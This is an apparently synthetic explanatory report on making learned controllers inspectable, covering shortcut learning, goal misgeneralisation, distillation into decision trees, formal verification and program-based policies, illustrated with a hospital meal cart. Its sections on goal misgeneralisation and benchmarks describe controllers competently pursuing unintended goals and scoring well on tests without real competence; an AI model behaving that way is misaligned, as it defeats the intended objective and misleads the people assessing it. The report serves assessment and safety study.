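# Making learned controllers inspectable: techniques that reveal what a machine-learning controller has learned

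## Learned controllers and what an assessor needs to know about them

A controller is the part of a machine that turns what the machine senses into what it does next. In a thermostat, it is one rule that an engineer wrote and anyone can read. In a classical robot, it is a chain of programs that engineers design separately to detect objects, plan the task and compute the arm's path, as *Vision-Language-Action Models: Experimental Insights from a Real-World UR5 Platform* (2026) describes. A learned controller replaces some or all of that chain with a neural network, which is a long series of arithmetic operations with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training procedure changes the parameters until the machine performs well. The result is a rule, called a policy, that no one wrote and that cannot be understood just by reading the parameters.

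This is awkward for an assessor, the person or body that must judge whether a machine is safe enough to deploy. In *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2024) consider learned controllers not yet mature enough for driving or medicine, and want people to be able to inspect the policies before they are used there.

### How a controller learns

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward summed over time. In the standard formal picture, which Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out, the machine is in some state s, takes an action a, receives a reward R(s,a) and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). The policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the later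 it comes. The Q-value of an action is the total future reward expected after taking it in a given state:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ × Σ P(s′|s,a) × V(s′)

Here the sum runs over all possible next states, and V(s′) is the total that the policy can expect from s′ onwards.

Suppose the designers of a hospital meal cart award it 10 points for a delivery, deduct 20 for a collision and set γ to 0.9. Points arrive one step after the move that earns them. From a junction, the cart can reach the patient in one move through a narrow passage, with a 5% chance of hitting a parked trolley, or in two moves through a wide corridor that is always clear. The passage has a Q-value of 0.9 × (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20) = 7.65 and the corridor has a Q-value of 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1, so the best policy takes the corridor. If the designers had deducted only 5 points for a collision, the passage's Q-value would be 8.325 and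 the best policy would take the passage.

*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) points out that when there are few states, a person can look up the Q-values in a table and see why one action beats another. A camera can deliver more different images than any table could hold, so deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network. Cheng and colleagues describe two main designs. A deep Q-network outputs a Q-value for every action, and the machine takes the action with the highest value. Proximal policy optimisation trains a network that outputs the action probabilities directly. The Q-network's outputs show how much reward it predicts from each action, but not what in the image led to the prediction.

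The other main way to train a controller is imitation. People perform the task, often by steering the robot remotely, and the network learns to reproduce what they did. The simplest version is behavioural cloning, which *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines as a search for the policy that makes the recorded demonstrations most likely. This is classification when the actions come from a fixed list, and regression when they are continuous, such as joint angles. Because imitation uses no reward, an assessor has only the recordings to start from and no written objective.

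Vision-language-action models apply imitation on a large scale. Such a model takes camera images, a written instruction and usually readings from the robot's own joints, and outputs a short sequence of movements. Developers start with a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text, and train it further on robot recordings (*World Model for Robot Learning*, 2026). *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, reports that most recent models have between 3 and 7 billion parameters, and that the widely used model π0 learned from about 10,000 hours of robot data. It also reports that developers now refine some models by reinforcement learning after imitation.

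### Why a good test score leaves the rule unknown

The usual way to judge a trained network is to test it on cases held back from training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) showed that the same training process can produce many networks that score equally well on this test but behave very differently in use.

The hospital cart should bring a meal to whichever patient has pressed a call button, which lights a lamp over the bed. Suppose that in the training ward, the patient who calls is always in the bed by the window. A cart that steers towards daylight will then earn the same reward and pass the same tests as one that steers towards the lamp. Daylight is a shortcut, meaning a cue that works during training but is not the one the designers meant the controller to use. If a patient by the door presses the button in a new ward, the cart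 that follows daylight will still weave between trolleys and give way to nurses, but it will deliver the meal to the window bed. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation, in which a controller competently pursues, in new conditions, a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training. A cart that jammed in the doorway of the new ward would also fail, but because it lacked skill.

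In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) define the difference formally. Let T be the instructed task, U the visual information needed to carry it out, Z an irrelevant visual cue and A the action. The intended policy is π(A|U,T); the shortcut policy is π(A|U,Z), in which the cue replaces the instruction. They then tested for this shortcut on a real two-armed robot instructed to put a cup on a left or right target. In the demonstrations, the left task always came with a purple cup and a blue towel in the background, and the right task with a green cup and no towel. Two closely related controllers both scored 100% on these familiar pairings, so those tests did not reveal any difference between them. When the researchers crossed the pairings, one controller still carried out the instruction in 47.5% of trials. The other never did, and instead always attempted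 the task that the cup and towel suggested. The experiment was small, with one training run per controller and twenty trials per pairing, but the gap between the two controllers is hard to attribute to chance.

Robot data seems to invite shortcut learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than a million robot recordings that many laboratories made separately, each with its own room, cameras and short list of tasks. The camera angle therefore identifies the laboratory, which in turn indicates the likely task. For two sub-datasets that share neither tasks nor viewpoints, they derive the strength of the false link between task and viewpoint as 4/(C + 4), on a scale from 0 to 1. C is the total variety of tasks and viewpoints within each sub-dataset, added across the two and measured in bits. With one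 task and one viewpoint in each sub-dataset, C is 0 and the strength is 1. With four tasks and four viewpoints in each, all equally common, C is 8 and the strength falls to a third. The derivation assumes that task and viewpoint are independent within each laboratory's data, which is only roughly true, but their robot trial supports the result. A π0 controller that had learned one instruction from viewpoint A and another from viewpoint B carried out the first instruction whenever it saw viewpoint A, whichever of the two it received.

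Gerigk and colleagues found that an assessor cannot determine what a controller has learned by auditing its training data alone. In simulation, with identical training data, π0 followed the irrelevant viewpoint in 99% of crossed trials. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never followed it, but completed only 10% of those trials correctly.

Public benchmarks have the same weakness. LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, is the most widely reported test of vision-language-action models, and leading models score above 90% on it. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that two of three such models fell to 0% when the objects were moved. When the bottle named in the instruction was removed, the arm still closed its gripper on the empty spot. When the instruction was replaced with a string of random letters, the arm made nearly the same movements as before. *What Are We Actually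 Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small controller that cannot read instructions and looks up each task by number. It still scored between 92.4% and 100% on LIBERO's four parts. The paper compares this to passing a written driving test by memorising the answer key. A controller that scores well on LIBERO may still be competent, but the score does not show that it is.

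Jiang and colleagues also raise a fair objection to tests like Zhou's. The altered scenes lie outside the training data, so a collapse may reflect weak generalisation rather than over-fitting to the test. They therefore moved the blocks in another benchmark, CALVIN, only within the range covered in training. The strongest controller they tried still dropped from 4.17 to 3.14 completed tasks out of five.

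Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the classic demonstration of goal misgeneralisation in controllers trained by reward, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, then put the coin in random places. The agent dodged every obstacle, generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They distinguish the intended objective, which is the reward used in training, from the behavioural objective, which is the reward the agent appears to maximise. Goal misgeneralisation requires that the agent score poorly on the intended objective and that pursuit of some goal explain its behaviour better than a mechanism with no goal does.

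A controller's behaviour is often consistent with several goals. For example, an agent that has learned to run right behaves the same as one that has learned to run towards a tall wall at the end of the level, and Langosco and colleagues had to build a level that separated the two goals to tell them apart. In another of their tests, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, a preference that its training score could not have revealed.

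More varied training helps, and randomising the coin's position in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training to minimise the worst-case shortfall from the best achievable reward rules the problem out in theory, though current algorithms do not always find the policies that the proof describes. But somebody has to think of moving the coin. The crossed trials of Gerigk and colleagues were decisive because the researchers had planted the towel themselves and so knew which cue to test. An assessor who receives a finished controller does not know which cues to cross, and looking inside it is mainly useful for finding out which ones to suspect.

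### Four questions for the assessor

What an assessor needs to know comes down to four questions, put here for the hospital cart.

- Which inputs does it act on? The lamp, the daylight, or something nobody has thought of, much as one Pong-playing agent turned out to follow its opponent's paddle instead of the ball.
- What is it pursuing? A cart can detect the lamp perfectly well and still head for the window, so a list of inputs does not settle this one.
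- Where will it fail? This takes in plain incompetence as well as wrong goals: wet floors, darkness, a ward laid out like none in training.
- Does it respect stated limits? The hospital may require that the cart never exceed walking pace within two metres of a person.

Unlike the others, the last question is about what "never" happens, so it covers every state the cart could reach. Trials sample only some of those states, so they can reveal a violation but can't prove that none exists. Proving that requires a form of the controller that a person or a program can check exhaustively.

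### Kinds of disclosure

In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2025) reviews over 250 papers on how to answer such questions. He finds no agreed way to classify them, but a few distinctions recur.

An assessor needs to know whether the controller is readable by design or explained afterwards. *TREX* (2026) calls these approaches intrinsic and post-hoc. In the intrinsic approach, the designers restrict the controller to a form that people can follow, such as a decision tree. In the post-hoc approach, they train an opaque network and later apply a separate method to explain it. Glanois and colleagues reserve "interpretability" for the built-in property and "explainability" for the later operation. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* adds a middle route, in which the learning algorithm produces explanations while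 it trains, early enough for someone to correct the reward. Distillation, which means training a simpler model to imitate a trained network, can fall into either category. If the hospital installs the simple copy in its cart, the copy is the controller and reading it is enough, but if the network still controls the cart, the copy only describes the network and may be wrong.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one decision, and a global one accounts for the whole controller. Saulières calls these action-level and policy-level, and adds a level between them for a particular sequence of events, such as the thirty seconds before a collision. Cheng and colleagues instead sort methods by what they single out: features of the input, critical moments, influential training data, or the model itself. The same technique gets a different label in each scheme. A picture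 showing which pixels mattered to an action is local, action-level and feature-level, while a decision tree distilled from the network is global, policy-level and model-level. The labels matter less than the fact that an accurate explanation of one decision guarantees nothing about the next.

Fidelity, meaning how closely an explanation or a copy matches what the controller does, is in tension with ease of reading. Saulières describes tree-shaped copies of a game-playing network that came closer to the original's performance as the trees grew deeper, but also became harder to interpret. Cheng and colleagues report that the usual check on fidelity is to remove the inputs or moments that an explanation marks as critical and see whether performance drops, then remove the unimportant ones and see whether it holds. High fidelity can still mislead. If the cart's network makes ten decisions a second,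 a copy that agrees with it on 99% of them departs from it about six times a minute, and the average does not show whether those departures happen in empty corridors or beside patients.

### Who needs which explanation, and when

Guidance from the University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme begins with the people who need the explanation. In *Interpretability requirements*, Ward observes that one project may have to explain an accident afterwards for legal reasons, while another cannot permit the accident at all and so needs to predict behaviour in advance. Developers mostly need global explanations, to find gaps in the data, choose between models and trace the causes of flaws. End-users and incident investigators need local explanations of individual decisions.

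Ward's groups are lay users, expert users and designers. An assessor working before deployment is most like a designer, since all four questions concern the controller's future behaviour across many situations. Unlike a designer, however, the assessor cannot rely on having watched the controller develop.

In the companion guidance, *Interpretability techniques*, Ward calls a model transparent if people understand how it works and explainable if they understand why it makes the decisions it does. He also distinguishes explanations that represent the model faithfully from those that only approximate it. He recommends that a project first state what people must be able to understand, then decide which type of interpretability would meet that need, implement a technique, put the result in a form its audience can use, and evaluate it. For the cart, the requirement might be that, before it enters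 a new ward, the assessor can name the cues that determine which bed it approaches. A heat map of one camera frame would not meet this requirement, however clear it was. The evaluation checks whether the explanation suits its audience and whether it is faithful to the system's actual process, since an explanation can easily meet one of these criteria without meeting the other.

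## Copying a neural controller into a decision tree or a state machine

A decision tree is a branching series of tests that ends in an action. A tree for the hospital cart might first test whether the nearest person is closer than two metres. If so, the next test is whether the cart is moving faster than walking pace, and if it is, the cart brakes. Each test or action is a node, and the action nodes are called leaves. An assessor can trace the path from a situation to an action by hand, and a computer can check every path, including those that no trial has taken.

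Good decision trees are hard to train directly by reinforcement learning, so researchers usually train a neural network first and then distil it into a tree. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a distillation method that much later work builds on. On cart-pole, a task in which a cart must move to keep a hinged pole upright, VIPER scored the maximum 200 points, while an older method that trained trees by trial and error scored 104.

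### How VIPER builds a tree

The obvious way to copy a network is to record it at work and train a tree to predict its actions. The trouble is that the recordings contain only situations into which the network steers. A tree that brakes slightly late will end up closer to a trolley than the network ever does, and it will have no example of what to do there. An earlier imitation method, DAgger, solves this by letting the copy drive while the network supplies the correct answers. VIPER does the same and adds a weighting:

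1. Run the current tree in a simulator and record the states it reaches. In the first round there is no tree yet, so the network drives.
2. Label each state with the action that the network would take there.
3. Add these labelled states to those from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a training set from the whole pool, picking each state with a probability proportional to V(s) − min Q(s,a). This is the network's expected total reward from the state minus the Q-value of the worst action available.
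5. Train a new tree on that set and go back to step 1.

After a fixed number of rounds, VIPER keeps the best of the trees.

Suppose a nurse steps in front of the cart. Braking has a Q-value of 10 and carrying on has a Q-value of 0, so the state's weight is the difference, 10. In an otherwise empty corridor, passing a parked trolley on the left has a Q-value of 10 and passing it on the right has a Q-value of 9.5, so the weight is 0.5. The state with the nurse is therefore 20 times as likely to enter the training set, and a small tree will use its few tests to detect her rather than the trolley.

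The weight measures the reward at stake, which does not always match the danger. At the junction described earlier, the wide corridor had a Q-value of 8.1 and the narrow passage 7.65, so the weight is only 0.45, although the wrong choice brings a 5% chance of a collision. For networks that output only action probabilities, not Q-values, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability, so the weight reflects how much more likely the network is to choose one action than another.

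Bastani and colleagues prove that weighting limits how far the copy's total reward can fall below the network's. The proof requires a training procedure with mathematical properties that tree training lacks, so the guarantee does not apply to trees. Weighting still helped in their version of the video game Pong, where a tree needed 769 nodes for a perfect score with the weighting and 7,967 without it. However, in the Pong experiments Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) report in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, trees of equal size performed about equally well with and without the weights. Kohler and colleagues used a different kind of test in their trees and limited tree size in a different way, which may explain the disagreement.

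### What the proofs cover

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because computers can verify them. Their fullest proof concerns a toy version of Pong, in which the controller slides a paddle along the bottom of a box to keep a bouncing ball in. Five numbers describe the state: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle. The distilled tree had 31 nodes and played perfectly in 50 trial games.

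To prove that the tree never loses, the researchers tried to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the box always returns there within 40 steps. If it does, the game goes on for ever, because each return counts as a new start. Each path through the tree gives a set of linear inequalities describing where the ball and paddle go next. The researchers chained these together over all the steps and used Z3, a program that searches for numbers satisfying a list of constraints, to look for a game in which the ball does not return. If no such game exists, the tree cannot lose.

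Z3 found that the controller can lose, even though it had played 50 perfect games. If the ball starts close to one side of the box, the paddle can jitter back and forth and miss it. The researchers tried adding a test at the top of the tree that forces a safer action in that region, and separately tried making the paddle one unit longer. With either repair, Z3 confirmed in about five seconds that the controller never loses.

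This proof requires the exact physics of a very simple game, with no friction, a wall in place of the opponent and a ball that never moves too slowly. For the real Atari game, Bastani and colleagues had no equations of motion and could check only robustness, meaning how far the numbers describing a state can shift before the tree's action changes. They computed this for five states, in under three seconds each. Reluplex, a tool for verifying neural networks, took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four of the same states with a comparable network, and did not finish the fifth within an hour. Trees are much easier to check, but robustness does not establish that an action is correct, because a controller that takes the same wrong action at a state and everywhere around it is also robust.

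On the cart-pole task, a tree with one test and two actions kept the pole up in every trial. Z3 proved that the pole stays within its permitted angle, but only for ten steps (a fifth of a second in the standard simulation), from nearly upright starting positions, and with a linear approximation of the physics.

Bastani and colleagues also proved that a decision tree for balancing a cart-pole is stable, meaning that it returns the system to rest from anywhere in a small region around the upright position. They copied this tree from a conventional controller calculated from the equations of motion, because neither their neural network nor the tree copied from it was stable.

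In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) looked at what happens after the tenth step. They trained new cart-pole trees with VIPER and picked three with high scores, along with three trees that another method had trained without a network. Their verifier begins with a box containing every permitted starting state. The tree's tests cut the box into pieces, each with a single action. The verifier moves every piece forward by one step, encloses the result in a new box and repeats. Because the boxes are slightly too large, the verifier may raise false alarms, but a verdict of "safe" is a proof.

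All six trees had scored at least 490 out of 500, and the verifier proved them all safe for ten steps. It could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps, and it could prove one safe for only 27. The researchers also found actual failures in two of the VIPER trees. One of these trees failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so a test of 1,000 runs would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding a failure.

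### Making trees smaller and editing them

A computer can check a tree with 769 nodes, but few people could keep it all in mind. Trees grow this large partly because an ordinary test compares a single quantity with a fixed number. A tree limited to such tests needs a separate one for each range of heights to move a paddle towards a ball. Kohler and colleagues' method, INTERPRETER, also allows oblique tests, which compare the difference between two quantities with a fixed number, so it needs only one test to check whether the ball is higher than the paddle.

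With 64 nodes, these trees matched or beat the original networks on six of eight Atari games, while trees with only ordinary tests fell far short. They also matched the networks on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Swimmer, but failed on Walker2d and Hopper, which have to keep their balance.

INTERPRETER writes each tree as a short Python program, which people can edit. The program for Pong used the height of the opponent's paddle in one of its six tests. In normal play the ball and the opponent's paddle are almost always at the same height, so this shortcut works, but it fails if the opponent stands still after returning the ball. Kohler and colleagues replaced the opponent's height with the ball's in that one test. The program then played as well as before in the normal game and no longer did worse against the motionless opponent.

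They made a similar repair in Seaquest, a submarine game in which the player is meant to rescue divers, according to the manual, but earns no points for collecting each one. The distilled program rarely brought divers to the surface. With one added line, which sends the submarine upwards depending on a diver's position, the share of cases in which it saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. In both games, a person could find the fault by reading the program and remove it without retraining. The edits did not fix the original networks.

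Another way to get a readable tree is to prune a large one. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, count how often a controller visits each node, remove the least visited ones and run the tree again. They keep the cut only if the average reward stays above a set minimum. On a simulated moon landing, a tree with 1,024 leaves earned 90% of the network's reward, one with 116 leaves earned 52% and one with 32 leaves earned 78%. Scores varied so much between landings that the difference between the two smaller trees may not be meaningful, but a fairly small tree seems able to earn most of the network's reward.

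Pruning a tree by visit counts should worry an assessor, because the branch that handles a child running into the corridor may be the least visited. Ringer and Tokic recognise that some rarely visited nodes are crucial, so they check the reward after each cut. That check protects a branch only if the emergency it handles occurs during the trial runs. A fault like the one König and colleagues found in 12 of 100 million starts would pass unnoticed.

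These trees all work from named quantities such as positions and speeds. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, extend distillation to controllers that work from images. Over 1,000 games, they record 16 numbers that the network's image-processing layers compute from each image, along with the network's actions, and train a tree on the pairs. They also calculate a Shapley value for each number, which is its average contribution to the network's output across all the combinations in which it could appear. These values help explain the tree but are not used to build it.

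In the game MsPacman, the trees scored almost exactly as well as two of the three networks they copied. An assessor can trace a decision through such a tree. For example, if feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is below 1.97 and feature 11 is below 20.08, the tree chooses action 7, but nobody knows what feature 13 represents. The published trees are also cut to three levels for legibility, while the scores are for the full trees. Qian and colleagues gave 50 participants one of the trees to read, but a reader can follow its tests without knowing what in the picture the controller responds to.

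The third MsPacman network took the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, so its tree is a single leaf. Qian and colleagues set this case aside because any copy would match it. This tree would be the most useful of the three to an assessor because it shows at a glance that the controller was not responding to the picture.

### Controllers with memory

A tree's action depends only on the current input, but some tasks require memory. If a curtain hides the lit lamp for a few seconds, the cart should still approach the right bed. A recurrent neural network handles this by keeping a list of numbers from step to step and updating it with every observation, but nobody has assigned these numbers a meaning.

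Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, turn a recurrent policy network, a controller with memory, into a finite-state machine. This is a diagram with a limited number of states, each with its own action, joined by arrows that show which observation leads from one state to another. They first run the network and record its memory and the features it extracts from each image. They then train a separate autoencoder on each record, a network that compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs the input from it. Each element of the code must be −1, 0 or 1.

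They then insert the autoencoders into the original network, so that its memory and observations must pass through the codes. If the network plays worse, they train it further to match the original's action probabilities. Finally, they run it again, list every code and transition that occurs, and merge states that would produce the same actions given the same future observations.

A network that played Pong perfectly stored its memory as a 64-element code, which has about 10^30 possible values, but it used only 373 of them. Merging left three memory states and ten kinds of observation. Each observation led to the same state whatever had come before, so the controller made no use of its memory. The machines for Bowling and Freeway had only one kind of observation, so those controllers ignored the screen and played a fixed sequence of moves, which in Freeway was "up" at every step. In twelve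 trials on artificial tasks where the correct machine was known, the method recovered it eleven times, which is good reason to trust it on simple cases.

It did less well on Breakout, where the original network scored 773 and the best copy 423. After clearing the first wall of bricks, a player has to press a button to continue. The copy never pressed it and ran out of time. This moment is rare in the recordings, and the compression had removed the button press.

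Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, argue that merging states can also mislead the reader. In the merged machine for Pong, a single state covers moments of the game that look different to a person. They therefore start from the unmerged machine, collapse only the stretches without branches, and remove branches one at a time to see whether the score falls.

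In all seven Atari games they studied, researchers could remove every branch without lowering the score, leaving a fixed sequence of moves. One Pong controller had a branch that depended on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds, but either branch won the point. The researchers compare this to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes according to whether the temperature is odd or even.

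One analysis found a Pong controller that works without memory, and the other found some that work without seeing the screen. Both findings are possible because these versions of the games play out identically every time. Removing branches shows that the score does not depend on the screen, but the original controller may still respond to it, which could matter in a game that varied. Danesh and colleagues had less success where chance plays a part, as it does in a hospital ward. In a moon-landing task with random starts, 184 of 195 branching points remained after pruning, and in randomised Atari games the state machines were too complex to analyse.

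### From the copy back to the network

After Z3 found the losing game in toy Pong, Bastani and colleagues tried the same starting position with the original neural network. The network did not miss the ball, but they say they have no way of knowing whether it would miss others. A property proved for the copy, or a fault found in it, may not hold for the network.

Even a tree with high fidelity to the network may disagree with it at the dangerous moments. If the two agree in 98% of states, they will disagree on about 10 steps of a 500-step mission (500 × 0.02). If disagreements were spread at random, only about one mission in 24,000 would have none.

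The percentage of states in which a copy agrees with the original can be a poor guide to how much reward the copy earns. Bastani and colleagues constructed a mathematical example in which a copy that departs from the best policy in a single state earns nothing, while one that departs from it almost everywhere earns nearly the maximum. Qian and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they copied a moon-landing network. A tree agreed with the network in 78% of states but earned only 46% of its reward. A simpler formula based on weighted sums agreed in 73% of states and earned almost twice the network's reward.

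Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, try to carry a safety result from trees back to networks. They distilled the controllers of five simulated drones that share a 20 × 20 grid, and the trees agreed with the networks 97.9% of the time. A verification program then calculated a 0.3% chance of a collision per mission for the trees, within the limit of 1%. For the networks, the worst case is:

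chance of failure for the network ≤ chance of failure for the tree + H × ε

Here H is the number of steps and ε is the share of states in which the tree and the network disagree. With 200 steps and 2.1% disagreement, the right-hand side is about 4.2. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the formula gives no information in this case, as Farooq and Iqbal point out. To keep the extra term below one percentage point over 500 steps, the tree would have to agree with the network in more than 99.998% of states. To confirm this with 95% confidence, an assessor would need to test about 150,000 independent states without finding a disagreement.

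Farooq and Iqbal therefore simulated the original networks over 10,000 missions and found collisions in 0.2% of them, close to the figure for the trees. They also report that only 7% of the disagreements occurred when drones were within two cells of each other. But if drones come that close less than 7% of the time, the trees are less faithful at close range than elsewhere.

The simulations are good evidence about the networks, but the assessor could have run them without distilling the networks into trees. Distillation adds trees that an engineer can read. Each has about 1,800 tests, from which the engineer can extract the 8 to 15 nodes that lead towards a collision. An assessor who wants a proof about the network has to verify the network itself. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) reviews methods for doing this.

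### Deploying the tree

The fidelity problem disappears if the tree itself is installed and the network discarded. The price is usually some loss of performance, and it varies a great deal from task to task. Ringer and Tokic compared networks with trees of up to 1,024 leaves on simulated tasks:

| Task | Network's reward | Tree's reward |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 488 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
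| LunarLander (continuous thrust) | 262 | 236 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The trees lose little reward on the first three tasks but about half of it on the two running robots. An earlier tree by Bastani and colleagues lost only 4% of the reward on HalfCheetah, earning 4,014 points against the network's 4,189. But their network was much weaker, and their tree had 9,757 nodes. A tree of that size is still easier to verify than a network, but a person could hardly read it.

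When the tree itself is deployed, the faults that a verifier finds are also worth repairing. König and colleagues trace each failure back to earlier states from which the tree might still have recovered, and start half of the new training runs there. Their best results came from a task where a car must rock its way out of a valley. None of the original trees reliably got out within 200 steps from every starting position. In 53 of 60 retraining attempts, the verifier proved that the new tree always does, compared with 46 of 60 when they retrained without using the failures.

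On cart-pole, the same procedure raised the average number of steps proved safe from 64 to at least 93, while the average score fell from 496 to 423. The proofs never covered the full 200 steps, mostly because the verifier ran out of memory. Cart-pole has four state variables. A cart in a hospital corridor would need many more to account for the people and trolleys moving around it, and each added variable makes verification more work.

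A deployed tree also needs a source for its inputs. Kohler and colleagues read the positions of objects directly from the game's memory, which isn't possible in a real ward. Bastani and colleagues consider named inputs a reasonable requirement for safety-critical systems, since most proofs need a model of the world in those terms anyway. But in a machine with a camera, another neural network would normally have to turn the images into positions, and the proof holds only as long as that network is right. If it mistakes a sunlit window for a lit lamp, the machine will take the meal to the wrong bed even if its tree is fully verified.

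## Learning a controller as a readable program

The alternative to distillation is to decide first which forms count as readable, then search for a good controller among them. The resulting program is itself the controller, so there is no need to check how faithfully it copies another one. The search is the hard part, because a small change to a program can alter its behaviour abruptly or not at all, leaving the usual methods for training networks without a gradient to follow.

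### Searching a restricted language

*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) presents a small programming language for controllers. Its programs can look up past sensor readings, add up recent ones, do arithmetic and branch on a condition. The language allows far too many programs to search, so the designers also supply a sketch, which is an outline with blanks. A sketch for the hospital cart might read: if the nearest person is closer than __ metres, aim for a speed of __; otherwise, aim for a speed of __. The search fills in the blanks, and every program it can produce is readable.

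Verma and colleagues tested the idea on a car-racing simulator called TORCS. Their sketch allows programs that switch between PID controllers, a standard engineering device for closing the gap between a reading and a target. A PID controller adds up three terms: the current gap, the sum of recent gaps and the latest change in the reading, each multiplied by a constant. The search has to find the constants and the conditions for switching:

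1. Train a neural network to drive by reinforcement learning, and record a lap.
2. List outlines that the sketch allows, shortest first, and fit their constants so that the programs act as the network did. Race the closest matches and keep the one that earns the most reward.
3. Drive a lap with the current program. For each situation it meets, record what the network would have done there.
4. Try programs with a similar structure, and keep the one whose actions differ least from the network's over the whole record.
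5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the reward stops rising.

As in VIPER, step 3 covers situations that the network never gets into. When the researchers left out either this step or the sketch, the search ran for the full twelve hours allowed without finding a program that could finish a race. Without the network as a guide, the search found a program that drove slowly on the easier of two tracks and none for the harder one.

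One of the resulting programs controls acceleration and uses only two of the 29 sensors. It aims for an engine speed of 0.44, on the simulator's scale, when the car is almost exactly on the centre line and 0.40 when it is not:

acceleration = 3.97 × (target − engine speed) + 0.01 × (sum of the last five gaps) + 48.79 × (previous engine speed − current engine speed)

Suppose the target is 0.44 and the engine speed has risen by 0.01 per step to 0.42. The first term is 0.079, the second 0.002 and the third −0.488, so the command is about −0.41. The program stops accelerating before it reaches the target because the engine is speeding up quickly. A reader can also see that nothing in the program responds to the road ahead, so it aims for nearly the same engine speed on a straight as on a bend.

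The programs were slower than the network, taking 62 seconds a lap on the easier track against the network's 54, and 2 minutes 39 seconds on the harder one against 1 minute 50. But they finished on four tracks they had not trained on, and the network crashed on all four. Later papers often cited this as evidence that programs generalise better than networks.

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs coped with new bends simply because they drove slowly. They halved the weight on forward speed in the network's reward and retrained it. Of the 13 networks that learned the easier track, 10 finished one of its two unseen tracks and 9 finished the other. All four networks that learned the harder track finished both of its unseen tracks. The cautious reward had a drawback, as most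 training runs failed to produce a network that could complete the track it trained on. Still, the original result seems to owe more to cautious driving than to the program form, and an assessor should not assume that a controller will cope with a new ward because it is written in code.

Verma and colleagues also proved that the acceleration program's command always lies between −54.53 and 53.03, though they admit this is of little use because the simulator cuts commands to a set range anyway. They proved too that the command changes by less than 0.49 in a step when the engine speed has been almost constant. Neither proof shows that the car stays on the track, because that would require a model of the car as well as the program.

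A decision tree is also a restricted language, and researchers can now train one by reinforcement learning without a network to copy. This is difficult because each test in a tree gives a yes or a no, so a small change to a threshold usually has no effect on the tree's output. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) introduced SYMPOL, which builds on a technique for fitting trees by gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks. SYMPOL updates the tree directly with proximal policy optimisation, which avoids the loss of performance that comes with distillation. Each test checks a single quantity. An older approach trains "soft" trees, which are easier to adjust, but *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) notes that they are harder to read. A soft tree combines several quantities in each test and follows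 all its branches at once, so no single path explains an action.

### Letting a language model write the code

Recent work uses ordinary Python instead of the special language and the sketch. It also replaces the search procedure with a large language model, a network trained on text and code that can write programs. The language model proposes a controller, a simulator scores it, and the language model revises it. Once the search ends, the program runs without the language model.

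*Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Pong. The researchers give a language model a description of the observations (the position, size and velocity of each object on the screen) and the available actions, but not the rules or a demonstration. The language model writes a function that turns an observation into an action, and the simulator runs a game with it. The language model then receives the program, the score and a record of the game, and writes a new version. This happens 20 times, and the researchers keep the best program.

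One of the early programs moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and stopped within 8 pixels of it. It lost, with a score of −8, and the record showed the paddle repeatedly arriving late. The next version aimed for where the ball would be five steps later and tightened the margin to 4 pixels. It scored +18. In condensed form, with heights measured downwards from the top of the screen, it reads:

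```python
aim = ball.y + 5 * ball.dy     # height of the ball in five steps
if paddle.y < aim - 4:
    return "down"
elif paddle.y > aim + 4:
    return "up"
else:
    return "noop"              # stay still
```

The program uses no information about the opponent's paddle, so it avoids the shortcut that Kohler and colleagues had to edit out of their Pong tree. A reader can also see that it assumes the ball travels in a straight line, which means it will aim at the wrong place when the ball is about to bounce off the top or bottom wall.

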